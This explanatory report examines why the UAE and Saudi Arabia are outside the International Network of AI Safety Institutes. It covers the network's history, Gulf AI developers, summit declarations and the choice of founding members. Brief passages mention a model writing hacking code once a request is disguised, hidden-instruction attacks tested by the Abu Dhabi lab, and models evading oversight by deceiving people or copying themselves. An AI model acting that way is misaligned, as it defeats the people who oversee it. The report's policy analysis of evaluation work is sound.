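# The UAE and Saudi Arabia outside the International Network of AI Safety Institutes

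## The network and the two states outside it

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes is a group of government bodies that study and test advanced AI models and try to agree on how to test them well. Ten governments and blocs launched it in San Francisco on 21 November 2024: the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, France, the European Union, Kenya, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Australia. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia are not members. Both countries build their own large AI models, and both had endorsed declarations at the international AI summits before the launch. Neither the network nor either government appears to have publicly explained the two countries' absence.

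### Frontier models, evaluations and institutes

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of tasks, such as drafting a contract, fixing a computer program and answering a question about chemistry. Models that were at the frontier in 2024 no longer are, because newer ones are more capable.

Developers cannot tell from a model's design everything it will be able to do, so they and others test it. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or what a determined user can make it do. These can differ. For example, a model may be able to write code that breaks into a computer, refuse when a user asks for it, and write it anyway once the user disguises the request.

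To evaluate a model, an evaluator first decides what question the test should answer and picks a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The evaluator also sets the conditions under which the model produces its answers. A model given more attempts or computing time often scores higher, so laboratories that choose different conditions cannot compare their results. The next step is capability elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability through better prompts, extra tools and repeated tries. After careless elicitation, a low score may understate the model's ability. These steps make up much of the guidance that the network completed in July 2026, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). An evaluator can also test a whole product, including its filters,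 tools and data connections, rather than just the model.

An AI safety institute is a government or government-backed technical body that researches, tests and gives guidance on the risks of advanced AI. The UK and US governments announced the first two in November 2023, when the UK hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. According to TIME, they wanted the technical capacity to evaluate the safety of cutting-edge models themselves. Other countries followed with bodies under various names, such as France's National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security, and the European Commission takes part in the network for the EU. In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described its founders as safety institutes and "government mandated offices", so members did not have to be called institutes.

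### The network since its launch

The network grew out of the Seoul Statement of Intent, which ten countries and the EU agreed to at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. The founding members differed from the signatories. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), from the Washington think tank CSIS, records that Germany and Italy had signed and were potential members, but Kenya took the last founding place. The United States became the first chair. According to ANSI's *U.S. Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024), the launch agenda covered the risks of synthetic content (AI-generated text, images and sound), the testing of foundation models, and risk assessment for advanced AI systems.

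In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety". The UK took on a new role as Network Coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development, and does not mention the chair that the United States had held. The members describe a similar shift in their work. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from February 2026, says the network had refocused on the science underlying AI evaluation. The United States stayed in the network after the name changed, and its standards agency, NIST, published the members' agreed practices for automated testing under the new name in *International Network for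 Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*.

The UK government's list of December 2025 and the one AISI gave in July 2026, after a meeting in Seoul, both contain only the original ten members. Nothing public since July indicates that the UAE or Saudi Arabia has joined or applied, so both were very probably still outside the network in December 2026. The evidence that neither has joined is stronger than the evidence that neither has applied, because members would have good reason to announce a newcomer, whereas a government could apply, or informally ask the coordinator about joining, without anyone publishing it.

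### The Gulf developers

Three organisations in Abu Dhabi account for most of the UAE's large models.

G42, a technology group backed by Microsoft, released K2 Think V2 in January 2026 with the American chip company Cerebras Systems and the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI). MBZUAI (2026) describes the model as a reasoning system with 70 billion parameters. A reasoning system works through intermediate steps before it answers. Parameters are the numbers adjusted during training, and their count is a rough measure of a model's size.

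The Technology Innovation Institute (TII), the applied research arm of Abu Dhabi's Advanced Technology Research Council, makes the Falcon family of models. TII's *Big leap for UAE's homegrown AI* (2026) describes Falcon-H1R 7B, which has about seven billion parameters, and Falcon-H1 Arabic, both released in January 2026.

MBZUAI has since developed a much larger model on its own. On 3 September 2026 it released K2 Horizon, a set of six models, the largest of which has 375 billion parameters, with about 23 billion active at any one time. Combs (2026), in *UAE's AI university introduces world's largest 'fully open' models*, reports that another can run on a watch. "Fully open" is a stronger claim than "open", which often means only that anyone can download the finished model. Xing (2026), in *K2-Horizon*, describes a release that includes the training data, training logs, code and intermediate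 versions from every stage of training. An outside laboratory could therefore study how the models acquired an ability, as well as whether they have it, without MBZUAI's help. Xing reports that they lead or compete with strong open models of their size on coding and on agentic tasks, in which a model carries out a series of steps with tools. That is a respectable result, but a comparison with open models of similar size does not show that K2 Horizon is at the frontier.

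Saudi Arabia's central AI body is the Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority (SDAIA). It dates from 2019, leads the national strategy for data and AI, and is chaired by Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Saudi Arabia Doubles Down on AI Ambitions*. SDAIA also represents the kingdom in most international AI forums. It used to build models too, and its National Center for AI made the early versions of ALLaM, an Arabic language model.

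That work now belongs to Humain, the national AI company. Humain was formed through a merger that included SDAIA's model development team, and it took over ALLaM along with the staff, according to Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN to launch a powerful new Arabic AI model suite*. So the Saudi state's AI authority and its main AI developer became separate fairly recently. Humain presents the current version, ALLaM 34B, as building on SDAIA's earlier models, while Middle East AI News reported that the company had trained it from scratch. Both can be true if the company reused the experience and the data but not the old model itself.

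Humain announced its newest model, humain-m3, at the LEAP 2026 technology conference in Riyadh. It developed the 428-billion-parameter model with the Chinese company MiniMax. The model remains a research preview, and Humain plans to publish the weights (the trained parameters) once it has finished safety training, according to MENA Startup Digest's *HUMAIN Launches 428B-Parameter Arabic AI Model With Minimax* (2026). Humain reported that the model had the highest average score on seven public Arabic benchmarks, but sources differ on which models it was compared with. MENA Startup Digest describes them as "tested frontier models", while Middle East AI News describes them as "tested frontier Arabic systems", which could be a much weaker field. Either way, the result concerns Arabic and gives little indication of how the model compares with the frontier at programming or biology.

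Official Saudi claims go further. *Saudi Arabia ranks third globally in AI model development* (Joudah, 2026) reports that SDAIA, a state body, places the kingdom third in the world in developing leading models. SDAIA bases this on its count of eight large language models that the kingdom had developed by 2025, five of which it calls world-leading. The same article puts Saudi Arabia 15th in the Oxford Insights index of government AI readiness for 2025 and 19th in Stanford's AI Index for that year. Those indexes cover more than model-building, so they do not refute SDAIA's ranking, but a state body's ranking of its own country should not be read as a finding about capability.

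The term "national developers" may also become less accurate for G42 and Humain. An observer quoted by Fortune (2026) in September said that both want to stay within the American AI ecosystem and would keep their access to it by taking outside capital, possibly with an American majority. Humain's choice of a Chinese partner for humain-m3 is slightly at odds with that account.

### Does either state have a body that tests models?

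The UAE has had a state lab for testing AI since May 2026, though its work only partly matches what an AI safety institute does. The country's Cyber Security Council, the network equipment maker Cisco and the Emirati software company Open Innovation AI announced the National AI Test and Validation Lab. Digital Watch's *UAE launches national AI security lab for certification and cyber resilience* places it in Abu Dhabi. The lab tests AI models, applications and agents (systems that act on a user's behalf with tools such as a browser) before government bodies and companies use them. Those that pass receive a national certification mark. Private partners supply the technology, but the lab is a state facility because the Cyber Security Council governs it.

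Open Innovation AI (2026) listed six areas of assessment. Four are security and compliance work of a familiar sort:

- resistance to attacks, such as hidden instructions in the material that a model reads
- leaks of private data
- the integrity of the model files
- conformity with UAE rules

The other two are closer to a safety institute's concerns, since they cover a model's robustness and safety and the risks that arise when agents use tools. The announcement contains nothing on whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, on publishing research, or on working with foreign institutes. It is also a press release from a company whose software the lab runs on. The figure of tens of thousands of agents a year is a target, although the company described the lab as already operating.

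A more direct proposal came in July 2025, when the Mohammed bin Rashid School of Government (MBRSG), a government school in Dubai, argued for a UAE AI safety institute by that name. MBRSG's brief, *A Strategic AI Safety Imperative* (2025), gives the institute three tasks: advanced research on AI security, methods of verification, and international coordination. It bases its case on the UAE's strength in cybersecurity, its standing as a trusted partner of competing AI powers, and its large state investment in AI infrastructure. The lab came ten months later and its work partly overlaps with the proposal, but no public statement connects the two. The federal government does not seem to have announced the kind of institute MBRSG proposed.

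Saudi Arabia has rules and guidance on AI, but it does not appear to have announced a state body that tests AI models. In July 2026 SDAIA launched a national framework for managing AI risks. Arab News' *Kingdom launches framework for responsible AI adoption* (2026) describes it as a common method for public and private bodies to identify, assess, treat and monitor those risks. SDAIA had earlier published a draft Responsible AI Policy that includes a testing requirement. The consultation on the draft closed on 3 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026), a tracker of digital regulation.

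### Four relations to the network

A state can relate to this international work on AI safety in four ways, which are easy to confuse. For example, when G42 published its safety framework in February 2025, Aletihad's *G42 publishes its Frontier AI Safety Framework* (2025) presented it as reinforcing the company's commitment to both the pledges AI companies made at Seoul and the Bletchley Declaration. But the Bletchley Declaration was endorsed by governments, not by companies such as G42.

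Endorsing a declaration is the least demanding of the four. A government needs no laboratory or technical staff to put its name to a text about risks and shared aims. The UAE and Saudi Arabia have both done this, most clearly with the Seoul Ministerial Statement of May 2024, which ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to.

Stickings (2024) reported in *UAE developers join Google and Microsoft in global AI safety pledge* that two UAE developers, G42 and TII, were among the 16 that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at Seoul. None of the 16 was Saudi. The developers made these promises themselves, and the UAE government did not take them on by hosting the companies. TII belongs to a government research council, however, so its signature comes closer to a state commitment than G42's does.

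Contributing experts is a third kind of tie, and Saudi Arabia's contribution is more relevant than the UAE's. SDAIA took part in preparing the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment of advanced AI and its risks that originated at the Bletchley summit. SDAIA had also taken part the year before, according to Alriyadh Daily's *Saudi Arabia Participates in Drafting the International AI Safety Report 2026*. The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UN General Assembly Appoints Dr. Tuka Alhanai to Independent International Scientific Panel* (2026) reports the appointment of Alhanai, a computer engineer at New York University Abu Dhabi, to a 40-member United Nations scientific panel on AI. That panel is separate from the network, and its members have no role in the network's tests by virtue of their seats.

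Membership lets a government's own technical body join the network's exercises and help write its guidance. Ten governments and blocs are members, but the UAE and Saudi Arabia are not. Some of the network's methods are public, including the July 2026 guidance, which SDAIA and the Abu Dhabi lab can download. But the members will decide what goes into the next guidance, and AISI expects it to focus particularly on AI agents, the systems the Abu Dhabi lab was set up to certify.

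## What the UAE and Saudi Arabia endorsed at the AI summits

Four AI summits between November 2023 and February 2026 each produced a declaration that a wide group of countries could endorse. The UAE endorsed all four. Saudi Arabia endorsed three and is missing from the published list for the Paris statement of February 2025. Two more declarations followed in Paris in November 2026, one on the safety of frontier AI and one on children. As of 10 November, neither state was on the list for the frontier AI declaration, but the UAE signed the one on children.

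| Text | UAE | Saudi Arabia | Kenya |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | Yes | Not on the list of 12 February 2025 | Yes |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Paris Declaration on AI safety and security, 9 November 2026 | Not on the list of 10 November | Not on the list of 10 November | Not on the list of 10 November |
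| Paris declaration on children, 10 November 2026 | Yes | Unclear | Unclear |
| Member of the network | No | No | Yes |

Only the first two texts are older than the network, and Kenya, the UAE and Saudi Arabia have the same record on both. So a missing endorsement cannot explain why Kenya became a founding member and the Gulf states did not. Saudi Arabia is absent from the Paris list, but that list came three months after the network was founded.

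### Bletchley Park, November 2023

The UAE and Saudi Arabia were among the 28 countries that endorsed the Bletchley Declaration on 1 November 2023, according to the UK government's press release, *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023). The United States, China and the EU also endorsed it.

According to Duncan's *Bletchley Declaration targets 'harms' in a new age of AI*, Omar Sultan Al Olama, the UAE's minister of state for artificial intelligence, represented his country. Saudi Arabia's representative is less clear. The UK's list of confirmed attendees, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), includes the Saudi government but names no officials from any country. The same list puts Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute (TII) under academia and civil society, with universities and charities. At Seoul, TII appeared among the developers instead.

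Most of the declaration records what governments agreed about the risks. They agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether intentional or not, and were most concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. They also agreed to identify risks of shared concern and to support a network of scientific research on frontier AI safety. Both Gulf states had therefore backed shared research on frontier safety a year before the International Network of AI Safety Institutes launched, although the declaration was not referring to that network.

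In its strongest language, the declaration assigns developers of unusually powerful AI systems "a particularly strong responsibility" for making them safe, including through testing and evaluations, as Duncan quotes it. For many of the governments present, this responsibility fell on other countries' companies, but in the UAE and Saudi Arabia it fell partly on the state itself, if their models counted as frontier AI at all, because TII and SDAIA were state bodies that built models.

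### Seoul, May 2024

Six months later, at the AI Seoul Summit, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed on a longer and more specific text, the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). It lists both Gulf states and Kenya, but not China, and identifies ministers only by country. Neither Gulf state took part in the summit's smaller leaders' session, which produced the Statement of Intent that led to the network.

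Ministers described two kinds of severe risk. A model might give real help to non-state actors who want chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission.

The ministers also recognised an "increasing role in promoting credible external evaluations" of frontier models developed in their own countries, where those models could pose severe risks. External evaluations are done by someone other than the developer. This is probably the most demanding passage in the statement for a country that builds models, but a government could use either condition to argue that it doesn't apply. It could say that its developers' models are not at the frontier, and the published results for K2 Horizon and humain-m3 would give that claim some support. It could also say that nobody has shown the models to pose severe risks,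 but this argument is weaker because evaluations are the way to find out whether they do.

Ministers planned to work with companies and researchers on thresholds, the levels at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. The Paris statement, issued nine months later, contains no thresholds. Some governments may have worked on proposals, but the summit did not adopt any.

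### What paragraph 1.6 commits a government to

Paragraph 1.6 of the Seoul Ministerial Statement matters most here because it covers much of the work the network now does. In it, ministers affirmed the role of AI safety institutes "and other relevant institutions" in international cooperation. They wrote that they "plan to share best practices and evaluation datasets, as appropriate", and to collaborate on guidelines for safety testing, through these bodies. They also aimed to make their countries' safety work compatible, partly by building partnerships between the institutes and the other institutions.

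An evaluation dataset contains a test's tasks, usually with the answers. A government that receives one can run the same test on its own country's models and compare the results. "Best practices" is a less specific term and could mean anything from a published guide to a conversation between engineers.

The phrase "other relevant institutions" let countries without an AI safety institute take part. This was presumably deliberate, as many signatories had none in May 2024. The statement does not define "relevant", so each government can apparently choose its own body. Saudi Arabia's obvious choice is SDAIA. The UAE could have chosen TII in 2024, and since May 2026 it could choose the Cyber Security Council, which governs the Abu Dhabi lab.

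"As appropriate" leaves much more open:

- **What to share.** A government could send a full set of test tasks, a description of them, or nothing.
- **With whom.** The statement names no recipient. A government that shares only with its closest allies is still sharing.
- **When.** There is no date, so a government that has shared nothing so far can still be planning to.
- **Who decides.** The statement gives the decision to nobody, so in practice it falls to the government that holds the material.

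There are good reasons for such a qualifier. Tasks that test whether a model can help make a pathogen may be dangerous to circulate. Developers could also train a model on leaked tasks, after which a high score would mean little. A government with a sensitive dataset would probably not have agreed to the sentence without being able to withhold the data. But the wording is not limited to sensitive material, so a government could just as easily use it to withhold a harmless dataset for commercial or diplomatic reasons.

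The qualifier comes after the words on sharing data and before those on testing guidelines. On a strict reading, the commitment to collaborate on guidelines is therefore slightly firmer than the one to share data, though both are only plans.

The UAE or Saudi Arabia could reasonably cite paragraph 1.6 when asking a network member for its methods, but the paragraph does not entitle them to anything. Ministers planned partnerships between safety institutes and other institutions, which would make little sense if the institutes meant to share only with one another. They also recognised a need for testing methods that take account of different languages and cultures, and both Gulf states have developers who work on Arabic models. However, any member could reply that sharing a particular dataset was not appropriate, and nothing in the statement would contradict it. A member that wanted Gulf test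 data could also cite the paragraph, but would be no more entitled to the data.

No one is responsible for checking whether the signatories do any of this. The statement includes no reporting requirement, no review date for paragraph 1.6 and no body to collect information on who has shared what. The statement from the next summit, in Paris, commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted the voluntary commitments launched there, but gave no account of progress.

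This makes it hard to judge either Gulf state's performance. Saudi Arabia has acted on a different part of the Seoul text, in which ministers resolved to work together on further scientific reports about AI risk. SDAIA took part in preparing the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. This is cooperation, but it doesn't show that SDAIA has shared or received evaluation datasets.

All ten members of the network signed the Seoul Ministerial Statement, which has 28 signatories, and their joint work is one way of carrying out its paragraph 1.6. Of the other 18 signatories, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain are linked to the network through the EU. The remaining 14, including India, Israel, Switzerland, the UAE and Saudi Arabia, have no link to it, so being outside the network is common among signatories. The UAE and Saudi Arabia stand out among the 14 because they build large models, though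 they are not the only ones with an AI industry.

### Paris, February 2025

The Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published the Paris summit statement with a list of 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission. The list includes the UAE and Kenya but not Saudi Arabia, the United States or the United Kingdom.

This list may not have been final. The French version, CNW's *Déclaration sur l'intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025), is dated 12 February 2025 and has the same names. But the UAE's state news agency put the number of countries at 61 that day, in Aletihad's *61 countries agree on 'open, inclusive, ethical' AI at summit in France* (2025). The list and the count of 61 may cover different things, or some countries may have joined late. It is therefore safer to say that Saudi Arabia is absent from Canada's list than that it refused to sign.

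The US and UK refused to sign the Paris summit declaration. The UK government cited concerns about national security and "global governance", according to The Khyber Mail's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. Times of Oman's *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration* (2025) reports that US Vice President JD Vance set out American reservations in a speech at the summit. Vance warned that too much regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off.

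Both countries belonged to the network, which was then less than three months old, and remained members after the Paris summit. The other eight members all endorsed the statement, as did 51 non-member countries, including the UAE, China and India. Whether a government endorsed the statement therefore does not show whether it belonged to the network.

The Paris statement is an imperfect test of this because it is mainly about access to AI, jobs, energy and market concentration. In its short passage on trust and safety, the signatories promise to keep working on transparency and on risks to information integrity, but they set out no plan to evaluate models or share tests. A government could reject this text and still care a great deal about testing frontier models. All ten members of the network had endorsed the Bletchley and Seoul texts, which do deal with frontier risk, and doing so may have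 been an unwritten condition of joining. It was not enough to secure membership, since both Gulf states had also endorsed those texts.

### New Delhi, February 2026

A year later, Saudi Arabia was again among the endorsers, as was the UAE. The New Delhi Declaration, as published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), lists the endorsements of 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. The other countries listed include Kenya, the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Russia, Iran and Israel.

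A declaration that all of these governments could accept was unlikely to require much. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in about two pages. In most of the text, the countries "take note of" or "recognize" initiatives that others may join if they wish. The section on secure and trusted AI favours voluntary, industry-led measures, and the declaration does not mention frontier AI or model evaluation. Its expectations on testing are weaker than those in the Seoul statement, which the two Gulf states had already endorsed.

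Two of the initiatives could be confused with the network. The Trusted AI Commons is a voluntary platform for tools, benchmarks and best practices that any country can use. It covers some of the same subjects as the network but is not part of it. The International Network of AI for Science Institutions has a name similar to the network's original one, but it is meant to help scientists use AI in their research. Participating in either initiative does not give a country a role in the network's tests.

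Sheikh Khaled bin Mohamed, the Crown Prince of Abu Dhabi, led the UAE's delegation, according to The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper. He was much more senior than the minister of state who went to Bletchley. The National also reports that the UAE will host the AI summit in 2028. India, also not a member of the network, hosted in 2026. Hosting would probably give the UAE more influence over the 2028 declaration than it has had over any other, but no say in the network's guidance.

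### Paris, November 2026

On 10 November 2026, The National's *UAE joins French AI safety declaration to protect children* (2026) reported that the UAE was among dozens of signatories. A day earlier, also in Paris, a different group of countries, which did not include the UAE, had signed a separate declaration on the safety and security of frontier AI.

The text that the UAE signed is probably the Paris Peace Forum's *Children First Declaration* (2026), which the forum launched on the same day. Its opening paragraphs deal with child mortality, hunger, displacement and education, and treat unsafe digital environments as one danger among several. ABC Color's *Más de 50 países se comprometen a situar derechos de infancia* (2026) reports that more than 50 countries pledged to put children's rights at the centre of their policies, including protection from AI. The National's *Noura Al Kaabi champions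 children's rights at Paris Peace Forum* (2026) reports that Al Kaabi, a UAE minister of state, spoke at a ministerial round-table during the forum. Signing this text shows some interest in how AI affects children, but it has little to do with the network's work on measuring what advanced models can do.

The frontier declaration is much closer to that work. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. They committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They also mentioned the network by name and recognised that it could help make evaluation methods and results "more comparable and accessible to countries across different regions". No earlier text on the list connects the network so directly with countries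 outside it.

The signatories also agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could hold benchmarking tools and the results of stress tests. This is firmer than paragraph 1.6 of the Seoul statement, which let a government withhold material whenever it thought sharing inappropriate. Under this agreement, a government would at least have to regard the findings as sensitive.

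The French AI safety group CeSIA nevertheless criticised the declaration as lacking teeth, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The wording partly supports this criticism. Developers promised to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and on incident reporting the signatories saw value in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". The declaration also has no procedure for checking compliance.

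This declaration is a better test than the 2025 statement of whether endorsement and network membership go together, because it is about evaluating frontier models. It endorsed the network's role, but only four of the network's ten members were on the 10 November list of signatories: Canada, France, Japan and the United Kingdom. The other five signatories were not members in their own right, although Finland and the Netherlands belong to the EU, which is a member.

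No Gulf developer signed the declaration either, although G42 and TII had both made the company pledges at Seoul, which it cites as groundwork. The companies that signed include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI.

The UAE and Saudi Arabia are not on the list of states endorsing the Paris call, but the list is too new for their absence to mean much. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), published on 9 November, listed only six states and described the text as open to new endorsements. Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom had joined by the next day. Bahrain was on both lists, so a Gulf government outside the network could sign from the start. The UAE and Saudi Arabia could still sign.

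## How the ten founding members were chosen

The United States published the list of the network's ten founders in September 2024. Nine of them had belonged to a group that the UK brought together ten months earlier, for a small session on the second day of the Bletchley summit. The UAE and Saudi Arabia were not in the group, although both had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration the day before.

### Two tracks at Bletchley

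The UK's programme for the summit, *AI Safety Summit*, split the governments between two meetings on the second day. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, would meet "a small group of governments, companies and experts", while the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, would meet her counterparts from other countries.

Sunak's group produced the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the text the network descends from. It names the EU and ten countries: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Ten companies also took part, including OpenAI, Anthropic and the French developer Mistral AI, but none from the Gulf. The governments recognised that they had a growing role in ensuring that frontier models built in their countries undergo external evaluations before and after release. They also planned to invest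 in public testing capability, explore staff exchanges and work towards shared testing methods. This is much closer to the network's current work than the Bletchley Declaration, which supported shared research in general terms.

The parallel sessions had a broader agenda. The chairs' notes, in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), cover deepfakes and disinformation before elections, and the use of AI in health care, public services and climate policy. They include no plan for joint testing. The notes do not list who attended, but any Gulf ministers who stayed for the second day were presumably in these sessions.

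Those ministers did get a role in the scientific report that Sunak had proposed. Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, announced that every country had committed to nominate experts for it. The report became the International AI Safety Report, to which SDAIA now contributes. The summit opened the report to all the governments present but kept the testing work for a small group, which helps explain why Saudi Arabia is involved in the report but not the testing.

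### Who was "like-minded"?

Sunak called the testing group "like-minded governments" and said that their agreement built on the G7's Hiroshima process on advanced AI and the Global Partnership on AI, a wider intergovernmental forum. The group included all seven G7 countries and the EU, which attends G7 meetings. The only other members were Australia, Singapore and South Korea, all close partners of the United States. The UK did not publish its criteria, but it seems to have started with the G7 and added a few friendly countries in the Asia-Pacific region.

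Sources differ somewhat on who was in the group. Before the session, The National's *Rishi Sunak to lead talks at first AI safety summit* (2023) listed the United Nations among the expected participants but left out Canada, whereas the final statement names Canada and not the UN. The US broadcaster VOA reported that the group consisted of countries "with shared values" and that China did not take part on the second day. But according to Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* (2023), China's government said that its vice minister had attended the senior meeting, and Britain declined to say why China was not on the list. Since Britain would not explain China's absence from the list, which drew the most questions, its silence about the Gulf states is weak evidence of why they were not included.

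Under the safety-testing statement, governments would work on external evaluations with "other governments with aligned interests and relevant capabilities as appropriate". This phrase describes the partners a government might choose for testing its own country's models, not the criteria for joining the group, but it is still a fair guide to what the participants valued. "Relevant capabilities" probably meant the ability to test models, which hardly any government had in November 2023. If it meant the ability to build them, the UAE had a better claim than several of the participating countries, because TII had already released its first Falcon models.

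The members aimed to expand their cooperation "with further countries", and in particular to help "developing country partners" build the capacity to test models. They also planned to share evaluation results with countries where a model would be used, if they could do so safely and appropriately. As users of American models, the UAE and Saudi Arabia could expect to benefit from these results without taking part in the tests.

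### From Seoul to San Francisco

The membership changed only once between Bletchley and the launch of the network.

| Government or bloc | Bletchley safety-testing statement, 2 November 2023 | Seoul Statement of Intent, 21 May 2024 | US announcement, 18 September 2024 | Mission statement, 21 November 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, Canada, EU, France, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, UK, US | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
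| Germany, Italy | Yes | Yes | Only through the EU | Only through the EU |
| Kenya | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| UAE, Saudi Arabia | No | No | No | No |

The eleven parties from Bletchley met again at Seoul. In the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), they referred back to the safety-testing statement and declared a "shared ambition to develop an international network among key partners", without defining "key partners". They said that their cooperation rested on "openness, transparency, and reciprocity", and listed "appropriate research security practices", which protect scientific work from theft and foreign interference, among the things they might promote. A government that doubted a newcomer's safeguards could have cited that phrase, but the statement does not apply it to any country.

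On the same day, Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, announced that her department would help launch the network. The department's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* describes it as an extension of work that the US institute had already agreed to do with its counterparts in the UK, Japan, Canada and Singapore and with the European AI Office. Six of the ten founders, including the United States, were therefore already working together, or had agreed to, before the network launched.

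The list of ten first appeared in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Raimondo and U.S. Secretary of State Blinken Announce* (2024), which called them the "initial members" and invited them to San Francisco. The list added Kenya and no longer included Germany and Italy separately.

The announcement does not explain either change. A reasonable guess for Germany and Italy is that they had no institutes to send and the EU could represent them. France is also in the EU but kept its own seat, and by then it had a national body to fill it. The Centre for Future Generations' *The global AI safety institute network, explained* dates France's AI evaluation centre to July 2024 and lists Germany and Italy among the countries that had announced little about their plans.

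Kenya's selection is harder to explain because, according to CSIS, it had not said whether it would set up an institute at all. *Kenya Joins Inaugural International AI Safety Network in San Francisco*, a report by the Kenyan broadcaster KBC, says that Kenya was the only African member and that its special envoy for technology, Philip Thigo, represented it at the launch. The organisers may have wanted a network that did not consist entirely of rich countries. That would fit the Bletchley group's promise to developing countries, and "advancing global inclusion" became one of the network's four priority areas. If that was the reason, Kenya was a better fit than either Gulf state.

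### The meeting in San Francisco

The members met on 20 and 21 November 2024. NIST's fact sheet on the network's launch describes the event as a technical working meeting. The members adopted their mission statement, agreed on six qualities that a risk assessment should have, including transparency and reproducibility, and reported on a first joint test led by the US, UK and Singaporean institutes. They had not yet settled how the network would govern itself or how often it would meet.

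Governments and foundations also committed more than $11 million to research on the risks of synthetic content. The United States pledged $3.8 million, South Korea $1.8 million a year for four years and Australia about $1.4 million a year. Other members announced nothing for this fund, so membership evidently did not require a large contribution. The UAE and Saudi Arabia could easily have afforded one in any case.

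Developers, academics and civil society groups attended parts of the meeting, and the organisers also invited scientists from governments outside the network. The fact sheet does not name those governments, so Emirati or Saudi scientists may have been there. In September, Raimondo told the Associated Press, in reference to China, that she was still working out which other scientists might come, according to ABC News' *Biden administration to host international AI safety meeting in San Francisco*.

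Public discussion of who was missing focused mainly on China. TIME called its absence notable and quoted Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, who did not want the Chinese Communist Party to "write the rules of the road". Neither TIME nor ABC News mentioned the Gulf. One of the few analyses that did was *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* by Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024), published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They listed the UAE, after China, as a non-member with AI development close to the frontier, and counted such gaps as a reason to expand the network. They did not explain why the UAE was outside it.

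### The closest thing to an official reason

Raimondo came closest to explaining the choice of members in an interview with NPR (2024) during the week of the Seoul summit. She spoke of cooperating with "like-minded countries that believe in democracy" and oppose abuses of civil rights. Asked about China, she said the United States was starting with like-minded countries but ultimately wanted as many countries as possible to take part. In her department's announcement that week, she had said that rules for AI should come from "societies that uphold human rights, safety, and trust".

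There is no sign that anyone used democracy as a formal test. Raimondo was describing a general outlook, in answer to a question about whether it was already too late to contain deepfakes. Taken literally, her description would exclude Saudi Arabia, an absolute monarchy, and the UAE, where hereditary rulers govern the seven emirates. But Singapore, where one party has governed since 1959, was in the group from the start. Four months later the White House also signed a statement with the UAE in which both governments committed to promoting AI that would "safeguard human rights and fundamental freedoms". The administration was apparently comfortable using this language alongside the Emirati government.

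Her answer does show that the first list was meant as a starting point. In later remarks published by the U.S. Department of Commerce, Raimondo counted ten members "with more underway". She may have meant more members or just more institutes, but the list has not grown.

### Inertia

The documents best support the explanation that the organisers kept inviting the same governments. Nine of the eleven parties from Bletchley became founders in their own right, and the other two kept a link through the EU. The Seoul statement builds on the Bletchley session, and the network's mission statement builds on Seoul. On this account, nobody had to reject the UAE or Saudi Arabia in 2024, because neither was already in the group.

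Inertia can't explain the original guest list, however. The best evidence available is the "like-minded" label, which suggests that countries were chosen for political alignment. The organisers could still change the list, as they did by adding Kenya between May and September 2024, and that was an obvious moment to consider others. They may have considered the Gulf states and decided against them, or the two governments may never have shown any interest, and the list would be the same in either case.

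### No obvious counterpart

The network was for institutes, and neither Gulf state had one in 2024. The Abu Dhabi testing lab came two years later.

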